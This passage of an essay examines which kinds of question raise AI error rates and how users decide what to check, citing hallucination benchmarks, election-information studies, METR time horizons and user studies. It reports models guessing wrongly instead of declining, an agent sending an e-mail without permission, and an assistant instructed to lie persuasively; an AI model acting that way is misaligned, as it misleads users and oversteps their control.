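Users who move to harder questions let more errors through only if models get more of those questions wrong, which depends on what makes the questions hard. Models do worse on rare facts than on common ones and fail more often on long tasks than on short ones. But the amount of schooling a question requires makes little difference. Models have solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, yet they still get voting deadlines wrong.

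### Facts that few texts contain

In the first stage of training, a program shows the model a passage, has it predict the next word, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right word more likely. A fact that thousands of pages repeat in different words gets thousands of small adjustments in the same direction. A fact on a single page may get only one, and later adjustments for unrelated text can undo it.

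Common facts also cause errors about similar but rarer ones. If most retention periods in the training text are twelve months, the model is likely to answer "twelve months" to a question about any retention period. It needs many examples of an exception to learn it, so its mistakes about rare facts tend to be plausible.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents relevant to each of a large set of trivia questions. BLOOM, a large model, got about 25% of questions right when there were around ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were around ten thousand. Common facts might be easier for some other reason, so the researchers also retrained a smaller model without some of the documents. It did worse on the questions those documents covered, which suggests that the number of documents itself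 matters. The models tested are now long out of date.

Mallen, Asai and colleagues found in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) that larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on popular facts, with little improvement on rare ones. Letting a model look things up helped most with rare facts. Assistants with web search should therefore have a smaller gap in accuracy between common and rare facts than these early models did, provided they find the right page.

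Few recent tests sort their questions by how often the subject appears in training text, so the size of the gap in error rates between rare and common subjects is uncertain for current models. There is still good reason to expect a gap, because the lower bound on errors derived by Kalai and colleagues applies to a model of any size. But the bound concerns only the first stage of training, and a model can avoid these errors by declining to answer when it doesn't know.

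### Guessing instead of declining

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual recall in law, health, business, software engineering and other fields. The firm counts each response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted, and calculates what it calls a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

This is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. The firm's reports from October and November 2026 show how much leading models differ.

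| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The 59% is calculated only from the questions that GPT-6.2 Astra did not get right, so it does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are wrong. A model with that rate would answer 29.5% of all questions wrongly if it got half of them right, but only 5.9% if it got nine-tenths right.

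Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest overall score on the leaderboard, got 79% of the questions right. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and gave a partial answer or none to the other 9%. These figures imply a hallucination rate of about 57%, close to GPT-6.2 Astra's.

A model's rate can get worse even as the model improves. Suppose it gets 60 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, for a rate of 50% (20 of 40). If it then learns the answers to ten of the questions it had declined, it still makes 20 errors, but its rate rises to 67% (20 of 30).

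The rate matters a lot, however, for someone who asks about rare topics. If the bookkeeper asks 20 questions that her assistant cannot answer correctly, a rate of 59% gives her about 12 wrong answers, and a rate of 4% gives her about one. When the more cautious assistant can't answer a rare question, it usually leaves a gap that she can see, so moving to niche questions would take more of her time but let few errors through. The third premise is therefore much stronger for some assistants than for others.

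Like Kalai and colleagues, Artificial Analysis (2025) blames the guessing partly on how developers grade models. Its net score subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so a guess helps only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. When the firm introduced the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly.

Some newer models guess less than their predecessors. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the guessing rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The later 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't show a reversal, because in October Artificial Analysis removed from its test the questions that had become too easy.

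Companies also use "hallucination rate" for other measures. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% and then, within hours, 2%. The 2% and the 51% evidently come from different tests, so both could be correct. Neither is the error rate that a particular user should expect, because that depends on what she asks.

### Local rules that change

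Even when many people ask a question, the answer can appear in very few sources. Millions of people ask how to register to vote, but the answer depends on where they live and can change between elections. Only a few official pages and local news reports may give the current rule for a particular place.

There is also usually more text about old rules than new ones. If people write about a rule at a steady rate, one that was in force for ten years has twenty times as much text as a replacement that is six months old. A model trained on all of that text will have processed far more about the old rule, and a search engine may list an old page first. The bookkeeper's twelve-month figure was an error of this kind.

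The best recent evidence comes from the 2026 US midterm elections. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on a study of seven services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI search. The researchers used Google's most popular search suggestions, word for word, as their questions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going on the wrong day.

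Across all the questions, which also covered candidates and their policies, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error. The 13.9% rate for local rules is nearly three times as high, but it includes outdated details that might not count as clear errors, so the true ratio could be smaller. Measured error rates depend heavily on the standard used. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes a September study in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated.

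The services made these errors even though they cited sources, giving about ten citations per answer across the whole study. A service can cite an old page or misread a current one, and the answer will look as well supported as a correct one.

Gardner's summary also contains an objection to the third premise: the choice of platform matters more than the choice of question. One in three of Claude's answers about voting was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. Anthropic says part of the test used its developer interface, which may have left some of Claude's safeguards inactive, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026). The nonprofit behind the study says it got comparable results on the web interface.

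That objection is a good reason to choose an assistant carefully, but the problem remains for someone who has already chosen one. A person who asks the same assistant about everything needs to know how its error rate varies across her questions, which a comparison between platforms does not measure.

### Longer jobs

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR tests models on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that gives the chance of success for each task length. A model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon means the model would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, not that it can work for two hours.

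On METR's tests, models succeed less often as tasks get longer, so the third premise holds there for length. But the horizon has grown very quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) puts it at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second estimate was very uncertain (95% range 5.3 to 66 hours) because METR had few tasks long enough to test the newest models.

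*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest measurements, published in November, which use a set of tasks that includes much longer ones. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows about tenfold in a year.

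A user will therefore see more failures if her jobs grow faster than the models improve. In five months, the horizon would grow about 2.6 times. A user who always has the newest model should see fewer failures than before if her jobs go from one hour to two over that period, and more if they go from one hour to eight.

Task length is also only a rough guide to whether a model will succeed at a particular job. METR examined how GPT-5, a 2025 model with a time horizon of about two and a quarter hours, did on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours. Its overall success rate was near 50%, but it succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who has watched an agent do one three-hour job well ten times has good evidence about that job, but much less about another job of the same length.

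Real work may be harder for models than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when their work was scored as a whole rather than by an automatic test. A user who relies only on such tests will therefore miss some failures.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates of models' time horizons, the length of job they can complete at a given success rate. At 80% success, he finds that estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam reconstructed the benchmark figures from models' general capability scores rather than measuring them directly, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But if he is even roughly right, models begin to fail on jobs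 much shorter than the benchmark estimates.

Anthropic's usage records suggest that Claude succeeds on longer tasks in customers' use than in METR's tests. In its fourth Economic Index report, from January 2026, Anthropic estimated how long a person would need for tasks that customers gave to Claude, mostly Claude Sonnet 4.5. In METR's tests, that model succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a person about two hours. In customers' use, it succeeded half the time on tasks of about 3.5 hours through the programming interface, which mostly businesses use, and on tasks of about 19 hours on Claude's website.

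Anthropic's two explanations are that people on the website can break a long job into steps and correct Claude along the way, and that they bring it tasks they expect to work. If the second is right, users already avoid some of the jobs where errors are most frequent, which weakens the effect of length in practice. A third possibility is that Claude overlooked failures that nobody mentioned, since it judged its own success from the conversations.

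### Questions that need more schooling

The same report gives the clearest test of whether specialist questions cause more errors. By its own judgment, Claude succeeded at 66% of tasks that required a college degree, compared with 70% of tasks that required less than a high school education.

That difference is far too small to support the argument. In the worked example earlier, hard questions had ten times the error rate of easy ones, so raising their share from 20% to 50% nearly doubled the number of errors. With failure rates of 34% and 30% instead, the same change would raise the number of failures by only 4%. Which of the two kinds a user checked would also make hardly any difference.

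The small difference may partly reflect how Anthropic measured success. Claude may have missed more failures on college-level questions, because wrong answers to them are harder for both Claude and the user to recognise. Users may also have avoided the specialist tasks they thought would go badly. Not every failure in these figures is necessarily a wrong answer, since a task can also fail because the result is incomplete or not what the user wanted. Errors could therefore rise more steeply than the figures show, though these problems are not evidence that they do.

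Years of schooling may be the wrong way to measure how specialized a task is. College-level tasks include many questions whose answers are in textbooks, so the average success rate could stay high even if models did badly on the obscure ones.

A question's field may affect the error rate more than the level of education it requires. METR found that time horizons in different fields grew at similar rates but from very different starting points, and it expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Someone who moves from software to another field could therefore face a much higher error rate, even if the new questions require less education.

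### Problems that are hard for people

The most serious objection to the third premise is that models often succeed at what people find hardest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, and had helped solve long-standing open problems. Models now prove famous open theorems, and computer programs have checked the proofs. Yet when GPT-6 Astra did not give the right answer to a factual question, it still gave a wrong one about half the time.

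A language model that can prove a new theorem may still misstate a deadline printed on a county website, so how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to where models make errors. The theorem follows from premises that the model can work through, and a mistake along the way leads to a proof that fails. The model can't work out a deadline this way and has to have learned it or found it on a current page.

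Training also favours problems whose answers a computer can check. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, has produced gains in coding and mathematics because a program can test the solutions, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm.

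METR's latest tests included tasks of that sort. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research group, tried six models on its own office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

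Developers can most easily train errors out of work that a program can check, which is often also the work that users can check with the least effort. A larger share of the remaining errors will then be in work that takes judgment to assess, where checking takes more effort and is less likely to find the mistake. Rare facts like the bookkeeper's are an exception, because they can be quick to check.

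Human difficulty still has some use as a guide despite this objection. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, and within software this measure predicts models' failures well enough to be informative. It becomes unreliable mainly across different types of work. A programmer can reasonably expect an agent to fail more often at a week-long job than at an hour-long one, but she can't infer from its success at the week-long job that it will get her local tax deadline right.

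### Errors that move with each release

Even an accurate idea of where models fail goes out of date. The highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis's test of factual recall was 56% when Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranked first and 67% when Claude Fable 5.1 did. It is now 79%. Fable 5.1's scores imply that it answered about 24% of the questions wrongly, twice as many as its successor, Fable 5.2. The comparison may understate the improvement, because the easiest questions had been removed by the time Fable 5.2 took the test.

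So a user may be right to check less than she did a year ago, even on rare subjects. An experienced user who learned in 2025 that a model could not manage an eight-hour programming job may now waste effort by reading every line of one. Checking is now more useful elsewhere, perhaps on jobs several times as long or on the parts that need judgment.

Errors can become rarer without becoming more evenly spread, as in Gans's model. Developers could also fix some kinds of error much faster than others, as the difference between mathematics and judgment suggests. The contrast between those kinds of error would then grow as models improved.

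### Which kinds of "harder" raise the error rate

The third premise is best supported for facts that appear in few texts, including local rules and rules that changed recently. The evidence includes an experiment that removed documents from training and a theoretical reason to expect errors on rare facts, although models can greatly reduce the harm by searching the web or declining to answer. Task length also supports the premise, as long as the length of users' tasks grows faster than models improve. The years of schooling a task requires give the premise almost no support, and a task's difficulty for people is an unreliable guide to model errors unless the tasks being compared are otherwise alike.

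Experienced users most clearly seek out other kinds of difficulty, which weakens the overall argument. Long-standing Claude users write prompts that require more schooling, but the level of schooling required barely affects how often Claude fails. There is no direct evidence that these users start to ask about rarer facts.

Length is the only factor with some evidence on both model errors and user checking, and that evidence comes mainly from software, where people can run the result to see whether it works.

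## Whether people check the risky answers and find the errors

To find the errors in risky answers, users have to guess which answers are doubtful and then recognize the mistakes in them. They mostly check answers that matter to them or look odd, which are not always the ones most likely to be wrong. They also find fewer errors on subjects they know little about.

### What people infer from a good answer

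A user who has seen an assistant answer some questions well has to guess how it will do on others. To study these guesses, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (*Do Large Language Models Perform as Expected?*, 2024) showed people whether a model had answered one question correctly and asked what this implied about its answer to another. They used about 19,000 of these judgments across 79 tasks to build a program that predicted how people would generalise, then compared its predictions with the models' actual performance.

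People generalised consistently, but the models' successes and failures did not follow the same pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people would choose to give it. This can happen if a weak model's obvious failures put people off, while a strong model's successes encourage them to use it for things it can't do. Those models are now old, and the study examined when people would use a model, not when they would check it. But someone who stops checking because the last fifty answers were good is also guessing from past answers how the model will do on the next one.

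People don't expect an assistant to be equally reliable on everything, though. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German institute of technology three times over about six months. In the last survey, 48% said all of the AI's answers to simple problems were correct, compared with 36% for difficult problems and under 5% for complex ones. The simulated user in the worked example was misled by holding a single belief about the whole assistant, whereas these people's beliefs varied with the type of problem.

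Their expectations would help them choose what to check only within one type of work. Across different types, how complex a problem looks to people is a poor guide to where AI fails. Someone who expected errors only on complex problems would have trusted the answer about certificates. Some users seem to realize that they don't know where AI is reliable. When Kelley and colleagues asked Americans what else they wanted to know about AI mistakes, one replied, "What categories are more reliable?"

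### Checking by stakes and by likelihood of error

Since a check's value depends on both the chance of an error and the damage it would do, a user with limited time can aim her checks by likelihood or by stakes, with quite different results. Suppose she gets 100 answers of each of four kinds and has time to check 200 of the 400. (The figures are invented, and every check finds the error if there is one.)

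| Kind of question | Error rate | Time lost per missed error | Errors | Time lost if she checks none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, minor | 1% | 10 minutes | 1 | 10 minutes |
| Common, serious | 1% | 100 minutes | 1 | 100 minutes |
| Rare, minor | 20% | 10 minutes | 20 | 200 minutes |
| Rare, serious | 20% | 100 minutes | 20 | 2,000 minutes |

If she checks all the serious answers, she misses 21 of the 42 errors but loses only 210 minutes. If she checks all the rare ones instead, she misses two errors and loses 110 minutes. Checking by stakes misses about ten times as many errors, but it still prevents 91% of the damage, so a user who checks this way may miss many errors and still be using her time sensibly.

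Choosing which answers to check by their stakes works much less well when serious questions look minor, as the bookkeeper's did. If half of the rare, serious questions look minor and the user doesn't check the answers to them, she misses ten more errors and loses 1,210 minutes instead of 210.

Many people say they are more likely to check AI output when more is at stake. In May 2025, Kelley and colleagues at Google and the Ad Council asked people whether, why and how they checked it, and got 890 usable answers. Three-quarters said they checked at least sometimes. Some checked when the topic was important, the task was for work or a mistake would embarrass them in front of others. Others didn't check because they never used AI for anything important. About 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or absurd, or contradicted what they knew. Because people answered in their own words,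 the 11% includes only those who thought to mention this.

*Assistant or Actor?* shows more directly how people distinguish between tasks. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several questions.

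| Task | Trust in the agent | Wanted it to ask before acting | Wanted to check the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline | 3.90 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| Write and send an e-mail to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 | 3.80 |
| Compare three internships | 3.95 | 2.50 | 3.65 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 | 3.15 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 3.80 | 2.40 | 3.35 |

Students trusted the agent less with the e-mail than with the assignment and wanted much more control over it, although the researchers considered the assignment the higher-stakes task. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that this was because the e-mail reached another person and could not be undone. With the assignment, the agent only identified the right file, and the student could look at it before submitting.

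This is good evidence that people give an agent more freedom on some tasks than on others, but much weaker evidence that they check the riskier tasks more. Students' desire to check the result did not differ significantly between tasks, although with only 20 students a moderate difference could easily go undetected. They wanted to check the assignment about as much as the tuition deadline. The strong reaction to the e-mail was also mainly about permission. All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent it without asking, and many who objected thought the message itself was fine.

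The study also doesn't show whether students noticed where the agent was more likely to err. They rated its work on the e-mail as less successful than its work on the other four tasks (3.70 compared with 4.30 or more), so quality may partly explain the lower trust. The researchers also cite earlier work by Biswas and others, in which people based their expectations of a multi-purpose AI on its early performance and were slow to revise them. They suggest that people may apply a general impression of an agent's competence across tasks but decide separately how much control to keep. If so, a user could take care to stop the agent from sending an unwanted e-mail without knowing which of its facts to doubt.

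### Suspicion depends on what the user knows

People who check whatever looks odd are trying to find errors, but an answer looks odd only to someone who knows roughly what to expect. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers use chatbots for their own research. Each spent half an hour thinking aloud while doing a task they had already planned. The study team told them only afterwards that it was interested in checking.

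Participants who knew a subject well noticed small discrepancies and followed them up. One saw that a chatbot had merged two items from a list in the original paper. Another thought a summary did not sound like the paper's authors and went back to the source. Participants who were new to a subject often did not check at all. When reading summaries, they checked selected points if they knew the paper and often accepted the summary if they didn't. This is nearly the opposite of what would catch the most errors, because a reader who knows a paper is less likely to be misled by a bad summary of it.

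Two participants said that unfamiliar topics called for more care, and one of them asked the chatbot for sources because she knew so little about an evaluation method. But when she came across an unfamiliar term, she said, "I have never heard of this. So this is, I guess, useful," and moved on without checking the claim.

Some people in the American survey described a better rule. One respondent told Kelley and colleagues that they might skip checking on a subject they knew well enough to judge, but otherwise always looked the information up. People who follow this rule check the answers whose mistakes they are least likely to notice just by reading. Kelley and colleagues don't report how many people do this. They warn that people who check only when something seems suspicious will skip answers whose errors are all hard to spot.

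Confidence is also linked to how much effort people make. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they had used AI at work. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people who were more confident in their own ability to do the task reported more. If this is cause and effect, a user who comes to trust an assistant on familiar work and then uses it in an unfamiliar field has two reasons to think less critically, because they trust the assistant more and their own ability less. But the workers were describing their own behaviour, and critical thinking covers more than checking.

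Six of the 16 researchers in the think-aloud study also put off checking, saying they would verify a claim when they came to use it in a thesis, paper or dataset. This is an efficient way to focus on higher-stakes claims, since most of what a person reads during research never reaches the final text. But a false claim can influence which papers someone reads next and which ideas they drop, long before they write anything. Visani Scozzi and colleagues also point out that a postponed check may never happen.

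A single case shows how one reassuring check can lead a user to check a risky kind of output less, even within a few minutes. A participant who had received inaccurate quotations from a chatbot before looked up the second quotation in an answer. Both halves of it were in the paper, though in separate sentences. The participant then accepted the next two quotations and never went back to the first.

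The think-aloud method probably makes people look more careful than they are, because it records the doubts they voice but misses most quick decisions not to check. The participants also worked with sources professionally, so people in other jobs may check less.

### Checks that miss the error

Even when these researchers tried to check, they often had trouble. Some links led to the wrong page or to one that no longer existed. When one participant asked a chatbot three times for sources in a new research area, it invented references in a proper academic format and kept repeating the same two links. Participants who searched a paper for a phrase sometimes found nothing because the chatbot had reworded it. A failed search can mean either that the claim is false or that the wording has changed, and a reader may have to read the whole paper to find out which.

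Other checks gave false reassurance. A research tool had wrongly labelled one study a systematic review, which is a summary of all the research on a question. The chatbot correctly described the paper as a "study", but the participant believed the label instead. Because he did not want reviews, he excluded the paper without opening it to check.

Chatbots also made sources look more relevant than they were. They often began an answer by restating the question, and listed papers whose titles seemed to fit. Several participants discovered only after closer reading that the papers did not support the point. In the formula for undetected errors, reading the titles counts as checking the answer, but with a low detection rate. To raise that rate, the user would have to open the papers, which takes much longer.

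Some participants used more reliable methods. One distrusted a chatbot's arithmetic and recomputed an example in a programming environment. Others searched for a reference in Google Scholar, which can show that a paper exists but not that it supports the claim. People find only the kinds of error they test for, so two people who both "check the references" may catch very different shares of the errors.

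### When the assistant argues back

Chatbot users can also check an answer by questioning the assistant itself. This is easy, but the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* suggest that it often fails to expose a wrong answer, at least when the assistant is trying to persuade. Participants rated their confidence in their own answers before discussing five of the questions with the assistant.

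In the first experiment, each participant's last conversation was about a question they were very unsure of, and the assistant always disagreed with them. It persuaded them 82% of the time when its answer was wrong and 76% when it was right, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On questions like these, people showed no detectable ability to tell the assistant's good arguments from its bad ones. Their accuracy on the last question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after.

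People did better when they were sure of their answers. In the first two experiments, the first conversation was about a question participants had answered with high confidence. When the assistant disagreed with them, it persuaded 84% if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. They knew enough to resist some bad arguments, but more than half still gave up a correct answer. The third experiment found no clear difference between these rates in the first conversation, but did find one across the first four.

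Much of the harm came from the assistant's explanations. In the third experiment, the last question was one that participants had answered correctly, with about 95% confidence on average. The assistant persuaded 42% of them when it argued for the wrong answer, compared with 17% when it stated the wrong answer without a reason. Asking a chatbot to explain a doubtful claim may therefore leave someone more convinced of an error.

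People can also sense that an assistant is unreliable and still follow it. In the second experiment, participants weren't told the right answers. They rated, from 1 to 7, how often the assistant had been wrong. The assistant that had been right in the first four conversations got an average rating of 3.0, and the one that had been wrong in all four got 4.0. Yet on the final question, the two were about equally persuasive, at 90% and 89%.

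These figures are probably worse than those for ordinary use. The researchers told the assistant to be as persuasive as possible, allowed it to lie, and chose puzzles that people get wrong about half the time. An ordinary assistant may admit a mistake when a user questions it. The experiments did not test looking things up, but they are a reason to open a source instead of asking the assistant whether it is sure.

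### Harder problems and less confidence in checking

The German surveys by Hümmer and colleagues are among the few studies that track both AI use and people's confidence in checking solutions over time. Between the first and third surveys, the share of participants who used AI rose from 52% to 74% for difficult problems. The share fell slightly for simple problems, from 62% to 57%, and stayed at 48% for complex ones. Over the same period, fewer participants felt able to check whether a solution was correct.

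| Confident of being able to check a solution | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple problems | 100% | 94.3% | 86.4% |
| Difficult problems | 85.7% | 91.4% | 68.1% |
| Complex problems | 65.0% | 72.7% | 59.1% |

In every survey, people felt less able to check complex problems than simple ones. This matters for the fourth premise because a user who focuses her checks on the hardest work is checking where she is least sure she will succeed. The decline over time is much less certain. The surveys had 21, 36 and 23 participants, some people left and others joined between them, and the researchers ran no significance tests. For difficult problems, the fall from 85.7% to 68.1% is a change from about 18 of 21 people to 15 of 22, which could easily arise by chance.

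Participants also solved four mathematical problems. Their confidence moved in the opposite direction on the hardest one, which was to maximise a profit under several constraints.

| Hardest problem | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked ChatGPT | 41.2% | 44.0% | 63.6% |
| Thought the solution was correct | 63.6% | 81.3% | 93.8% |
| Thought they could prove it | 66.7% | 63.6% | 80.0% |
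| Gave the correct answer | 50.0% | 46.7% | 47.8% |

More people used ChatGPT and more felt sure of the result, but the share of correct answers hardly changed. This doesn't establish that ChatGPT made them overconfident, because not everyone used it and the researchers don't separate the answers of those who did from the rest. Some of the wrong answers may have been produced without ChatGPT.

The accuracy figure for the third survey also needs care because the sources give different values. *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues, 2025), an earlier companion paper, reports in its abstract a gap of up to 80.8 percentage points between how often people thought they were right and how often they were. That matches an accuracy of 13.0%, or 3 people out of 23. The later paper reports 11 correct answers and 12 wrong ones, which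 gives the 47.8% in the table above, but one of its summary tables still has 13.0%. The 47.8% is more believable because it comes with a full count and is close to the results of the other two surveys.

With the higher figure, the gap shrinks from 80.8 points to 46, but the two percentages still describe different groups. The 93.8% who were confident can't be a share of all 23 participants. It matches 15 out of 16, so at least seven participants are missing from the confidence figure. If 15 people thought their solution was correct and only 11 in the whole survey had the correct answer, at least four of the 15 were wrong. The data therefore show overconfidence on the hardest problem, but it could be anywhere from modest to severe.

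People's reports of their ability to check also don't measure what share of errors they find. The researchers could have measured that only by planting errors in the AI's output. People who become less confident about checking may have lost skill, or they may have learned how hard it is to verify an AI's work, in which case their confidence is now better calibrated.

### Why the hardest answers may get the fewest checks

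Answers to harder questions usually contain more errors, but checking them also tends to take longer and catch a smaller share of the errors. A sensible user may therefore check answers to moderately hard questions and leave the hardest unchecked. Suppose that a missed error wastes an hour of the user's time and that the other figures, again invented, are as follows.

| | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
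|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2% | 10% | 20% |
| Detection rate | 90% | 80% | 30% |
| Average time saved by a check | 1.1 minutes | 4.8 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Time a check takes | 2 minutes | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Worth checking? | No | Yes | No |

A ten-minute check of a hard answer is worth the time only if a missed error would lose the user at least 167 minutes. Even if she checks every hard answer, 14% of them still contain undetected errors, compared with 2% of the easy answers that she never checks.

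This may partly explain why Anthropic recorded less human involvement in complex tasks than in simple ones. To tell such a choice apart from complacency, researchers would have to measure how many checks people make, how long the checks take, and how many errors they find.

When a check is unlikely to work, users can instead do the task themselves, ask someone who knows the subject, or not act on the answer. Several participants in the think-aloud study abandoned an unsatisfactory answer and went to a search engine or a paper they already knew. Abandoning an answer protects people from its errors even if they never find them, so a low detection rate on hard questions does the most harm when people act on the answers anyway.

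Rare facts are an exception because they can be quick to look up. The bookkeeper only needed to suspect her error to find it. A developer who gives an agent a week-long job can be almost certain that the work contains a mistake and still not have the days needed to find it.

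## Signals that direct checking to doubtful answers

The bookkeeper could have caught her error in a minute if something had made her doubt the answer. Designers have tried to prompt such doubt, for instance by colouring uncertain figures on the screen, which helped people in the car-choosing experiment. A good signal could reduce undetected errors even if people checked no more often than before.

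### Where a confidence score comes from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the more widely it spreads those probabilities, the less certain it is. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives the usual measure of this spread, called entropy:

H = −(sum over possible tokens of p × log2 p)

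If the model gives "twelve" a probability of 90% and "thirty" 10%, the entropy is 0.47 bits. If it gives each of them 50%, the entropy is 1 bit. Averaging the entropy over all the tokens gives one score for the whole answer. This score takes almost no computation, but it mixes uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. If a model splits its probability between "twelve months" and "a year", the score rises even though both mean the same thing.

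Asking the same question several times avoids this problem. A program groups the answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. With five answers, the entropy is 0 if they all agree and 2.32 bits if they all differ. This method would have exposed the invented birthdays that Kalai and colleagues collected, since three attempts gave three different dates.

Repeating a question can't expose an error that the model makes every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model's standard reply and 15 further attempts all give the same wrong answer. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), agreement across five attempts was little better than chance at separating right from wrong answers about common misconceptions. The bookkeeper's twelve-month figure may well have been a self-consistent error, because many old texts about the regulation would give the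 same figure. Repeating a question should therefore catch invented facts more often than outdated ones.

Users can also ask the model how sure it is or notice how confident it sounds, but both signals are only generated text. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that 15% of strongly worded answers from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, were wrong. Such answers were wrong more often in Mandarin (18%) than in English (11%).

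Researchers can train a separate program to predict errors from the model's internal activity. Most users of commercial assistants can't do this because they have no access to that activity.

### Calibration and ranking

To measure calibration, researchers usually sort answers into ten bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

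A confidence score can have a low calibration error and still not help users choose which answers to check. An assistant that is right 80% of the time could attach "80%" to every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but users couldn't tell from the scores which answers were wrong. Researchers separately measure how well scores rank right answers above wrong ones, as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 0.5 if the ranking were random.

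*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compares both measures on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. The results are averages for models without extended reasoning.

| Source of the score | Calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Stated confidence | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Program trained on internal activity (SAPLMA) | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| Score from the model's attention patterns | 0.05 | 0.61 |

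The attention score has the lowest calibration error here and the worst ranking. Which measure matters more depends on how the user decides what to check. A user with time for ten checks needs good ranking to start with the most doubtful answers. If she applies the break-even rule, she also needs good calibration, because she compares the error rate with a fixed threshold.

### Confidence on rare subjects

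Models often state far too much confidence in their answers to niche questions. In *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models about local customs, history and expressions in 11 language groups. Most of the models they plotted were right only 20% to 50% of the time when stating a confidence above 90%. The test exaggerates the problem somewhat because its writers looked for hard questions and reviewed those that models answered too easily.

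*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested the effect of rarity more directly by comparing popular and unpopular products. Models recommended Amazon products, some of which were not in the catalogue. When the target product was in the most popular quarter, 52.1% of Mistral's recommendations and 50.0% of Claude's were in the catalogue. When it was in the least popular quarter, the shares were 28.2% and 40.0%. The models' average stated confidence barely changed. Filtering out low-confidence recommendations reduced the share of invented products by a median of only 0.02 percentage points.

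A model's confidence scores can be too high overall and still rank its answers well by how likely they are to be correct. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave models the symptoms of real patients and asked for a diagnosis. Eight small models put the right disease first in about 40% of the less rare cases but in at most 4.6% of the ultra-rare ones. Their stated confidence in the ultra-rare cases remained much too high. Even so, one of the eight, Qwen-32B, scored 0.90 on how well its confidence ranked its answers.

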